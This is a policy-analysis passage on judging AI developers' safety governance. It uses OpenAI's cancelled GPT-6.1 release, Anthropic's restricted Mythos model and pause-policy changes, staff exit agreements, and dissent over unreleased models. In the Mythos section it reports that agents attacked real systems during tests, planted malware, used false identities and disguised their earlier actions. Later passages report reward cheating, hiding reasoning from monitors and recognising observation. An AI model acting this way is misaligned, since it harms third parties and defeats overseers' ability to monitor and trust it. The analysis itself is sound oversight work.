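OpenAI said it called off the release out of caution, which may be true, but several other motives would have produced the same announcement. The company had just been forced to warn federal agencies about its agents, and it faced legal risk from Florida's court action and Alabama's August subpoena. In the same month, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described both OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing for expected stock market listings. A listing could be a reason to release the model or to hold it back, since investors like new products but dislike scandals. OpenAI may also have had a better model nearly ready.

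| Possible reason | Internal records that would support it |
|---|---|
| Caution about the test results | Release criteria that predate the tests, and minutes in which managers cite the scores |
| Recent incidents | A plan to release that managers reversed after the government-website cases came to light, with no new test results in between |
| Legal risk | Lawyers' advice against release that came before the safety team's recommendation |
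| The stock market listing | Messages to or from bankers about how the launch might look to investors |
| A better model on the way | A product plan that had already replaced GPT-6.1, or computing time already moved to GPT-6.2 |

The possibility that OpenAI had a better model coming matters most for judging how much the cancellation cost. GPT-6.2 came out at most nine weeks after the cancellation, even though OpenAI had paused training of its latest models on 25 September. Either training resumed soon enough to finish GPT-6.2 by November, or the model was largely complete before the pause. If it was largely complete, managers could have known that cancelling GPT-6.1 would cost them only a few weeks' sales before GPT-6.2 replaced it. However, Gangwar reports that people expected GPT-6.1 to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, and that OpenAI might have announced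 it at its developer conference the day after the news broke. Anyone with access to the training logs could check how far along GPT-6.2 was in September.

The dates in these records would probably be more useful than the stated reasons. People write minutes knowing that a regulator or an opposing lawyer may read them, and a manager worried about a lawsuit is unlikely to record that as the motive. The order of events is harder to misrepresent, such as when the scores arrived, when someone first proposed cancelling, and when the lawyers got involved. Motives can also be mixed. A safety team may have wanted to stop the release for weeks and won the argument only because the government-website cases made managers nervous.

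A regulator might reasonably not care why OpenAI cancelled the release. If the company did so because it feared lawsuits and bad press, it responds to outside pressure, and a licence is one form of that. Such a company might behave well for as long as someone monitors it.

Decisions that nobody outside the company can see are harder to judge. A firm that cares mainly about publicity could cancel a launch and let its own staff keep using the model. Jain said that development should be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or with customers, and an examiner could check whether OpenAI acted accordingly. OpenAI had introduced what it calls blocking alignment evaluations, which a new Astra model must pass before staff can use it widely. If GPT-6.1 passed those and then failed the release test, OpenAI applies a lower standard to internal use than to release, which may or may not be sensible.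 If it failed them and staff used it anyway, the cancellation would deserve much less credit.

### What the missing scores would change

OpenAI's public statement is equally consistent with a small or a large increase in how often the model exceeded its scope. If, for example, GPT-6.1 did so in 3% of runs and GPT-6 in 2%, few firms would have given up a launch over the difference, so cancelling would be a sign of unusual care, or perhaps of overreaction to a noisy test. If the rate instead jumped from 2% to 30%, almost any firm would have cancelled, if only because customers would soon have noticed.

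In the earlier example of 100 careful and 100 careless firms, perhaps 40 careful firms and 5 careless ones would cancel after the mild result, so 89% of the firms that cancelled would be careful. After the alarming result, perhaps 95 careful firms and 80 careless ones would cancel, so a cancellation would raise the chance that a firm is careful only from 50% to 54%. That is no more than the examiner learned from a written safety policy. The numbers are invented, but clearly the worse the result, the less credit a firm earns by acting on it.

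It would also help to know how many tests OpenAI ran. Suppose a firm compares a new model with the old one on 20 independent tests, and the two are equally good. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a significant decline, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least two will. "Worse on two evaluations" might therefore mean very little, or that the model lied to its users constantly. To grade the decision, an examiner needs the size of the declines and the scores on the other tests. These are result evidence in the strict sense, and a record of who decided what, and when, cannot replace them.

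### Checking a standard instead of a score

A defender of governance-based licensing can instead make the milder demand described earlier, that the firm set a standard beforehand and keep to it. Nobody would then need to decide whether cancelling GPT-6.1 was wise. An accountant could check the standard and the decision from dated documents, and could also check whether the people who ran the tests had a stake in the launch.

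OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts would suit this kind of check. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the rule covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. An examiner could sample severe alerts and use the log times to count how often staff met the limit, without learning how well the models performed.

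The approach would also help with a cancelled release. If OpenAI had written down in August that no model may exceed its scope in more than a stated share of runs on a named test, the examiner would need only the document's date and a pass or fail from whoever ran the test. If no such document exists, the examiner can learn that from structural evidence alone, and it would mean that OpenAI chose its threshold after seeing the scores. That choice might still have been good, but a firm that decides case by case may decide differently when the next model is worth more.

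If the threshold is vague, the examiner would still have to look at the results. OpenAI's written definition of "Critical" hacking ability covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Someone has to decide how many is "many" and which systems count as hardened. "Better aligned than the last model" would be an even vaguer threshold, as the conflicting tests of GPT-6 Astra show.

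A firm can also follow a bad standard faithfully. If it promised to cancel any model that lies to users in more than half of test runs, it could keep that promise for years while releasing very dishonest models. The examiner would recognise that the limit is too lenient only by knowing what rates are normal for such tests and how much harm they imply. The regulator could instead approve the tests and limits for the whole industry in advance, and then not examine individual scores. It would still need staff who understand evaluations when it set the limits and each time the tests went out of date, which could be every few months at the pace of OpenAI's releases in 2026.

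Compliance checks also give the most careful firms no credit for doing more than the rules require. Suppose GPT-6.1 had passed every written standard, and OpenAI's safety staff had stopped the release anyway because something in the transcripts worried them. That would be better evidence of a good safety culture than following any rule. But an examiner who only compared decisions with written standards could not credit the company for it, because no rule required the cancellation.

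## A model held back, then released: Anthropic's Claude Mythos, April to August 2026

Anthropic made such a decision on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it would not offer the model to the general public. It limited access to selected organisations that maintain important software, which could use the model only for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), did not require the restriction.

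Anthropic was responding to tests in which the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers could have used that ability as easily as defenders. The company had also been uneasy earlier, when it saw signs during training that the model would be very capable. For the first time, it ran a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely. Wide internal use began on 24 February.

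### Release, withdrawal and return

On 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has filters that redirect requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older and weaker model. Members of Project Glasswing got Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the hacking filters. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and had found none. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

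Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. But the June release followed a plan Anthropic had announced in April, when it said it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted that statement at the time. The statement set no measurable standard for the safeguards, however, so outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had met its own condition.

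On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. It used export controls because Congress had passed no law for licensing AI models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back in late June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's filters. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replies that every model it tested could write the same code, including its small Haiku 4.5. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. If Anthropic is right about the finding, it had no reason to withdraw the model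 on its own initiative, and an examiner should not mark it down for waiting until the government acted. If the finding was more serious than Anthropic says, the company was slow to respond, even though the dates and decisions are the same.

### Whether the leap in hacking was real

The April restriction is open to the same doubt. The most thorough outside check is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then exploit it, which means working out how to use the flaw to make a system misbehave. The review treats the two steps separately.

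To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models equally good, but several of their comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Other comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. An examiner would therefore need to know the score, which version the testers had and how hard the test was.

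The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

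There is strong evidence of a jump in exploiting flaws, which is a good reason for Anthropic to keep the model away from attackers. The evidence is weaker for a jump in finding flaws, which would be the main reason to hurry the model to defenders. The UK institute's own test, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found a step up over earlier models. However, Quinn reported for the technology news site Digit that the test could not establish whether Mythos Preview could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems.

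The size of the jump also affects how long the restriction should have lasted. If ordinary progress would have produced an equally dangerous model seven months later, the nine-week restriction gave defenders a little under a third of the possible head start before Anthropic began to rely on its filters. That share rises to about two-thirds at the low end of Epoch AI's range and falls to about a sixth at the high end, so the restriction could have been a thorough precaution or a rather short one.

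### Caution, publicity or product strategy

Willison took the restriction as caution, finding the security risks credible and the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, similarly thought that AI had crossed a threshold in hacking, but after accounting for the model's size and the time since earlier models, he did not see it as a break in the overall trend. The policy institute IAPS went further in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), urging policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk.

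Others suspected that Anthropic was seeking publicity. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a reader of Anthropic's documents who complained that the company was describing a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate, and "planting seeds in the hype garden". Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* puts the chance of exaggeration at 50%, although his podcast had published an explainer that expressed alarm about the model.

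The evidence for product strategy is mainly Anthropic's pricing and timing. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as the June models. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity in June, when it warned subscribers that it might have to take Fable 5 out of their plans after two weeks. A company short of capacity has commercial reasons to start with a few customers at a high price. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* also notes that the public release came as the company prepared for a possible stock market listing. The $100 million in credits is evidence against this explanation, though credits cost a company less than their face value.

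The plausibility of each explanation depends on the test results. If Mythos Preview had been no better at hacking than its rivals, the restriction would have protected nobody while making the product look formidable, and publicity would be the best explanation. Epoch AI's findings on exploiting flaws make that unlikely. They do much less to rule out product strategy, because a dangerous model can also be expensive to run, so restricting it may serve both safety and the firm's business. To separate caution from commercial motives, an examiner would need to know whether Anthropic had planned a small launch before the hacking results came in.

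Outsiders could settle more questions about Mythos than about OpenAI's cancelled release in September, because Anthropic published detailed results and let others test the model. This gives some support to defenders of governance-based licensing, since a licensing office could rely on reviews like Epoch AI's instead of running its own tests. But the office would still be using test results to decide how much credit the firm deserved.

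### What Mythos 5 did during tests

Anthropic had restricted its models to stop people from misusing them. In July, two groups of testers discovered that Mythos 5 had attacked real targets without being asked to.

After OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had each broken into a different organisation's systems. Mythos 5 had put malicious software on a public website for programmers, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic had told all three models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding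 between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the tests.

Anthropic acted quickly once it knew. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and identified all three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified the affected organisations, except one it could not reach, and on 30 July it told the public. None of the victims it reached had noticed anything, so it could probably have kept quiet for some time. But the earliest incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. An examiner would have to decide whether to grade the week in which Anthropic handled the incidents well or the three months before it, when Anthropic had no findings to handle because nobody had looked for them.

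On 28 July, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving a hacking test. On 4 August the institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The agents tried to get malicious code into public software and used false identities to win people's trust. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

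The number of runs with misbehaviour is a better measure than the count of 17 actions, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of its 35 (3%), which accounted for both of Sol's actions. The institute had made misbehaviour more likely by giving the agents open internet access, switching off the developers' filters and not instructing the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible by the intended route, though agents misbehaved in runs without that fault too.

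On 30 July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had been misled about the internet. That explanation does not apply to the UK test, where the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. When someone publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The institute still cannot say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. But this new evidence, which came five days after Anthropic's explanation, suggests that bad configuration might not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. Further tests are needed to judge whether Anthropic's explanation was fair or just convenient.

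Anthropic responded to the UK disclosure by saying it was investigating and calling for "a broader conversation" about how to test such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that Anthropic later halted training temporarily, tightened security and made organisational changes.

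### Rewriting the promise to pause

All these episodes concern how Anthropic acted on a result. A firm can also change the rule for how it must act, as Anthropic did on 24 February when it replaced its safety framework with a third version.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models outgrew its safety procedures, whatever other companies were doing. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's wording, which was that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as covering both development and deployment.

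Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Anthropic uses this term, roughly, for models that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
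- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches their precautions.

In other cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing. So it makes no firm promise to pause in a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when pausing would hurt it most.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. Test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that a more powerful model had arrived by the time they finished. The political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards. Anthropic also argues that if only careful developers pause, the least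 careful ones will set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a statement in which the company also cited "heightened competition."

If Anthropic could not keep the promise, it was better to withdraw it openly than to define the higher safety levels so loosely that any model would comply, an option the company says it rejected. But competition is a weak reason to drop a promise to pause. The promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when pausing meant falling behind.

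The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine companies, criticises the change. It finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. It calls on Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments", and on Anthropic to reverse the "RSP 3.0 walk-back" and restore the credibility of its commitments. The reviewers complain that companies that loosen their own commitments undermine everyone's safety frameworks. They still gave Anthropic the highest grade both for its framework (B-) and overall (C+). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word.

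### Judging a rule change without the results

The reviewers could see that the promise had become weaker by comparing the two texts, which are structural evidence, without any test scores. As with the thresholds that xAI dropped from its framework, the texts do not show whether Anthropic was correcting a bad rule or removing one that was about to restrict one of its models. Anthropic says it made the change "before we reach these higher levels". Readers can partly check this claim against its changelog and model announcements.

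| Date in 2026 | Change to the policy | What was happening with the models |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | The new version replaces the promise to pause | Staff begin wide use of an early Mythos Preview |
| 2 April | Anthropic revises how it applies the threshold for automated AI research | Five days later, it reports that Mythos Preview does not cross this threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model |
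| 26 May | It rewords the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come out two weeks later |
| 8 July | It rewords the automated research threshold again | Both models have been back on sale for a week |

Anthropic has a reasonable defence of at least one change, though the sequence looks suspicious. In April it admitted that, on a "very literal reading", Mythos Preview already met the biological threshold, because the model made expert teams more productive. Many other models did too, so the wording was too broad, and Anthropic said it would probably revise it. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold if it can stand in for the few world-class specialists such a project would need. Anthropic did not use the change to relax its protection. When it launched Fable 5 two weeks later, it extended its filters to most of biology and chemistry, because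 it was no longer certain that the old, narrower ones were enough. Someone who read only the changelog would have seen the looser threshold but not the stricter filters.

The July change is harder to assess. Anthropic decided that a model could make AI research dramatically faster than it would be without AI and still not cross the threshold, as long as overall progress was steady or slowing. The company argues that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, not steady progress. But the definition of "highly capable" depends on this threshold, so the change also affects when the remaining promises to delay take effect. The new wording kept a real result below the threshold if AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research that much in July, and otherwise only settled a hypothetical case. An examiner would need the company's own estimates from that month to determine which happened.

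The coincidence of dates in February raises a similar question. Anthropic must have worked on the new policy for some time before it took effect, and it says that the later decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not come from the policy. Yet by 24 February it had seen enough in training to order an unprecedented review. An examiner could compare the dates of the policy's drafts with those of the early test results.

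A regulator could avoid all this by applying a reworded threshold only to models whose training starts after the change. An examiner could enforce that rule from dates alone, and a firm would gain nothing by moving a threshold that its next model was about to cross. But the rule would also keep bad thresholds in force. An examiner who took the wording that Anthropic dropped in May literally would have had to treat many ordinary models as potential aids to weapons programmes. Firms would ask for exemptions, and the regulator would have to look at the models' test results to decide which requests were honest.

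## Staff who disagree: exit agreements in 2024 and the release debates of 2026

A firm's culture is also supposed to show in whether managers listen to staff who object to a decision, ignore them or punish them. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed away their right to criticise the company. This is the best-known case among AI developers, and the strongest counterexample to the claim that an examiner needs evaluation evidence to judge a developer's governance, because the problem was clear without any test results.

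### What departing staff had to sign

Technology companies often pay staff largely in equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes the employee's own, over several years. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement banned former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. The agreement came to light because Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing employee, refused to sign and told Piper about it.

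OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the reply, in which Altman also wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper then published documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Hasnain, citing the follow-up story, quotes a letter that told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed that letter. Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that held the equity, which gave OpenAI wide powers to take it back. The signatures do not prove that Altman knew, because an executive can sign a long legal document without reading every clause. An employment lawyer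 quoted by Business Insider called the threat "egregious and unusual".

Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May, six days after Piper's first report. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI promised not to cancel any vested equity, whether or not the person had signed, and released "a majority" of past employees from the ban on criticism. In 2026 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no non-disparagement clauses except in specific cases where the company and the employee agreed not to disparage each other. It added that its confidentiality clauses leave people free to report concerns internally or to regulators.

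### What the contracts reveal, and what they hide

An examiner could have found all this in any year from 2019 by asking for a blank copy of the exit paperwork. A lawyer with no knowledge of AI could have done the work. The terms required no sacrifice from OpenAI, so the case contradicts the premise that culture shows only in choices that do. The examiner could also have graded how managers handled bad news, since by Kwon's account the company knew about the provision for roughly a month and wrote to former staff only once the press had the story.

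A defender of the challenge can answer that contracts, like written safety policies, are better evidence that a firm is careless than that it is careful. Removing a clause takes little effort, and after May 2024 any competent lawyer would have advised it. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. Comparing the two companies' contracts today would probably reveal little about which company is more likely to stop a dangerous release. A firm can also be sensitive about its reputation and still test its models carefully.

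The contracts matter more because they make former employees' silence hard to interpret. For five years, a former OpenAI employee who said nothing in public might have been content, or might have been protecting several million dollars. An outsider who judged the company in 2023 by how few former staff complained could have mistaken the contract's effect for contentment. Someone who had watched managers bury a worrying test result would have had the same reason to keep quiet. An examiner should therefore read the contracts before interviewing anyone.

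### The resignations and the open letter

Piper's story appeared in the same week that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and then Jan Leike left the company. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members elsewhere in the company. Fortune (2024) reports that the team never received the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised it.

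That broken promise is a second point against the challenge. Giving safety researchers computing time is a costly choice, and an examiner could check it from usage records without opening an evaluation report. Leike's broader complaint is harder to check, because people who lose an argument about resources often feel that the company has its priorities wrong, and sometimes they are right.

In June 2024, a group of current and former insiders published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes the New York Times's summary of their charge, that OpenAI was putting profits and growth first as it tried to build human-level AI. Fortune (2025) reports that twelve former employees asked a judge in 2025 to let them support Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and accused the company of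 abandoning its non-profit roots. Nolan (2025) describes *The OpenAI Files*, in which two watchdog groups assessed the company's governance and safety culture from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts.

Outsiders have judged an AI developer's culture at length without test results, but they relied on a skewed sample. Satisfied employees rarely write open letters, and a watchdog that collects complaints will find some at any large company. An examiner would also want to hear from the people who stayed.

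### Good policies and bad records

In the July 2025 edition of its index of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so only after the press exposed its exit terms. By December, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shared details of theirs, and Anthropic had promised a public version. In the July 2026 edition, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two of nine companies with published policies.

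That edition also scores the policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points, drawn mostly from international standards. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while none of the other five scored above 1.0. The top four averages are close, but the individual scores differ a great deal.

| What the policy should provide | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports, with a way for investigators to write back | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
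| A separate channel for complaints about senior executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Written acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A statement that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Checks for retaliation for a year after the investigation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero can mean that the institute had no information, and it relied partly on companies' own survey answers, which it could not verify.

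The reviewers found that good policies did not guarantee good conduct, "most sharply at Meta". Sarah Wynn-Williams, once Facebook's director of global public policy, wrote a critical memoir called *Careless People*. Meta went to arbitration, claiming that the book broke a non-disparagement agreement she had signed when she left. An emergency ruling now bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. The institute concludes that Meta's active enforcement of the agreement undermines its "reasonable" policy scores.

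In the institute's survey, Meta replied that all its personnel have access to a comprehensive whistleblower policy. It is also developing a way for staff to report, anonymously if they wish, any breach of its AI safety framework or any catastrophic danger. Reports would go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The reply describes procedures but doesn't address the enforcement. Although a company may treat a memoir differently from a warning about a model, an engineer with doubts about a model would still notice the fines in the memoir dispute.

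Meta's average score hid the problem, but one line of the table showed it. Of the four companies with substantial policies, only Meta scored zero on whether its policy states that such agreements cannot block safety reports. An examiner who read the policies line by line would have known to ask Meta about enforcement.

Individual dismissals are harder to judge than contracts. In January 2026, OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT, and gave sexual discrimination as the reason. An AI engineer claims that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google disputes. A sales employee told a London tribunal that Google had retaliated against her for reporting a manager, and the judge dismissed all her claims, but an examiner who only counted accusations would have counted hers against Google. Settling these disputes means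 establishing people's motives, as employment tribunals do, and knowledge of AI evaluations would not help with that.

The index has its own slant. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The institute concedes that relying on observable practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

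### Doubts about models nobody outside has seen

The dissent of 2026 is different in kind because it is about the models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and in internal tests they have been difficult or impossible to contain or control.

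The sources gave two technical reasons. Under reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at earning rewards by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. The most advanced models also sometimes hide their reasoning from monitors or write a misleading version of it. One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

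Staff disagree about what to do. Some think the problems can be fixed, others want to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that responsibility starts in training, and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". As an example, Anthropic said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. An examiner could check that delay against dated records. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management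 rift over model risks* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised after the company's stock market debut not to give in to pressure from business or politicians. Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving over the same fear, that commerce was coming before safety.

"Many employees" is vague. The two dozen sources could represent a large part of the relevant teams or a worried minority, and some may not work at either company. The report also doesn't show managers releasing a model over these objections, because the models in question are still unreleased. The employees who wanted training to stop have a clearer grievance, because both companies continued training.

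OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024 were bad whatever its models could do, so an examiner can judge them without seeing test results. In the release debates of 2026, as with the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the right response to dissent depends on what the tests found. Managers who listened politely and carried on might be sensible if a model got round its monitors once in 10,000 runs, but reckless if it did so in one run out of five. The examiner also cannot judge managers by whether they agree with staff, because the staff want incompatible things. Keeping a model internal, for example, would satisfy one group of objectors and alarm another.

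This is the best evidence in the dispute over staff that governance depends on evaluations. But even an examiner who had all the test results might not be able to settle the matter. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has warned, according to The New Voice of Ukraine, that models increasingly recognise when someone is watching them, which makes their real behaviour harder to test. People inside the companies probably disagree partly about how far to trust a reassuring score.

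### Judging how objectors fare

A middle position asks less of the examiner, who would check whether the firm recorded the objection, whether it reached the board, whether someone with authority answered it in writing, and whether the objector was punished for it. The examiner would not have to decide who was right about the model. A competent auditor could do most of this from dated documents and personnel files, and could look for punishment by comparing objectors' pay, promotions and departures over the following year with those of colleagues in similar jobs. None of the nine companies scored anything for this kind of monitoring, so a regulator that required it would be asking for something new.

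An examiner could start with formal overrides. The institute's reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. As long as leaders have that power, the examiner can ask how often they have used it, whether they gave reasons, and whether the board learned of each override before or after the release.

One objection to this approach is that almost every release has some dissenters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten of 100 releases are unsafe, and that at least one person objects to nine of the unsafe ones and 72 of the 90 safe ones. Of the 81 releases with an objection, nine are unsafe, or 11%, barely above the 10% rate for all releases. The share of people who object may be more informative. If at least a quarter of those who saw the results objected to six of the unsafe releases and only three of the safe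 ones, two-thirds of the releases with that much dissent would be unsafe. An examiner could collect real figures without reading any evaluation scores. Managers could defeat the measure by showing the results to fewer people, so the examiner would also have to record who had access.

A lack of public complaints is also ambiguous. In the 2026 index, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no public record of whistleblowers, retaliation or disputed agreements. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted the absence of reported incidents. Staff may be quiet because managers fix problems before anyone needs to complain, or because they are afraid. Their contracts help to tell these apart, as would a confidential survey. The institute's own standard is that at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, with no credible case of retaliation in the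 past two years. The examiner could also check whether engineers argue freely about minor matters but never about releases. If so, either the releases have given them unusually little to object to, or they have learned to avoid the subject.

The harder problem is that a firm can follow the whole procedure and change nothing. If it logged every objection, sent each one to the board and answered them all with the same courteous paragraph, the examiner would notice the repetition. A more careful firm would write specific replies, explaining that the test was unrealistic or that a filter would block the behaviour, and nobody can judge such replies without understanding the test. Counting how often objections changed a decision would help a little, but a firm whose staff were wrong 40 times out of 40 would have the same count as one that never listened.

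So under the middle position, an examiner can establish whether a firm treats objectors fairly, but not whether it gives their objections the weight they deserve. A licence could reasonably require fair treatment alone. Fear stops staff from warning anyone who could act, and an examiner can look for it without judging the model. In the case Mills reported, the examiner could ask both companies for every written objection from the months before the article. If there were almost none while staff were taking their doubts to a reporter, the internal channels would not be working, regardless of the test results.

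## Grading the process apart from the result: US bank stress tests

US bank supervisors have tried grading how a firm handles a test separately from how it scores. From 2011 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank, reviewed the largest banks every year and could reject a bank's plans on either of two grounds. It made a quantitative objection if the bank would have too little capital left after a simulated crisis. It made a qualitative objection if the bank was bad at working out how much capital it needed, even if it had plenty. Unlike in a fit-and-proper test, which assesses the people who run a bank, the Fed was grading work those people had to produce every year.

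### How the yearly review worked

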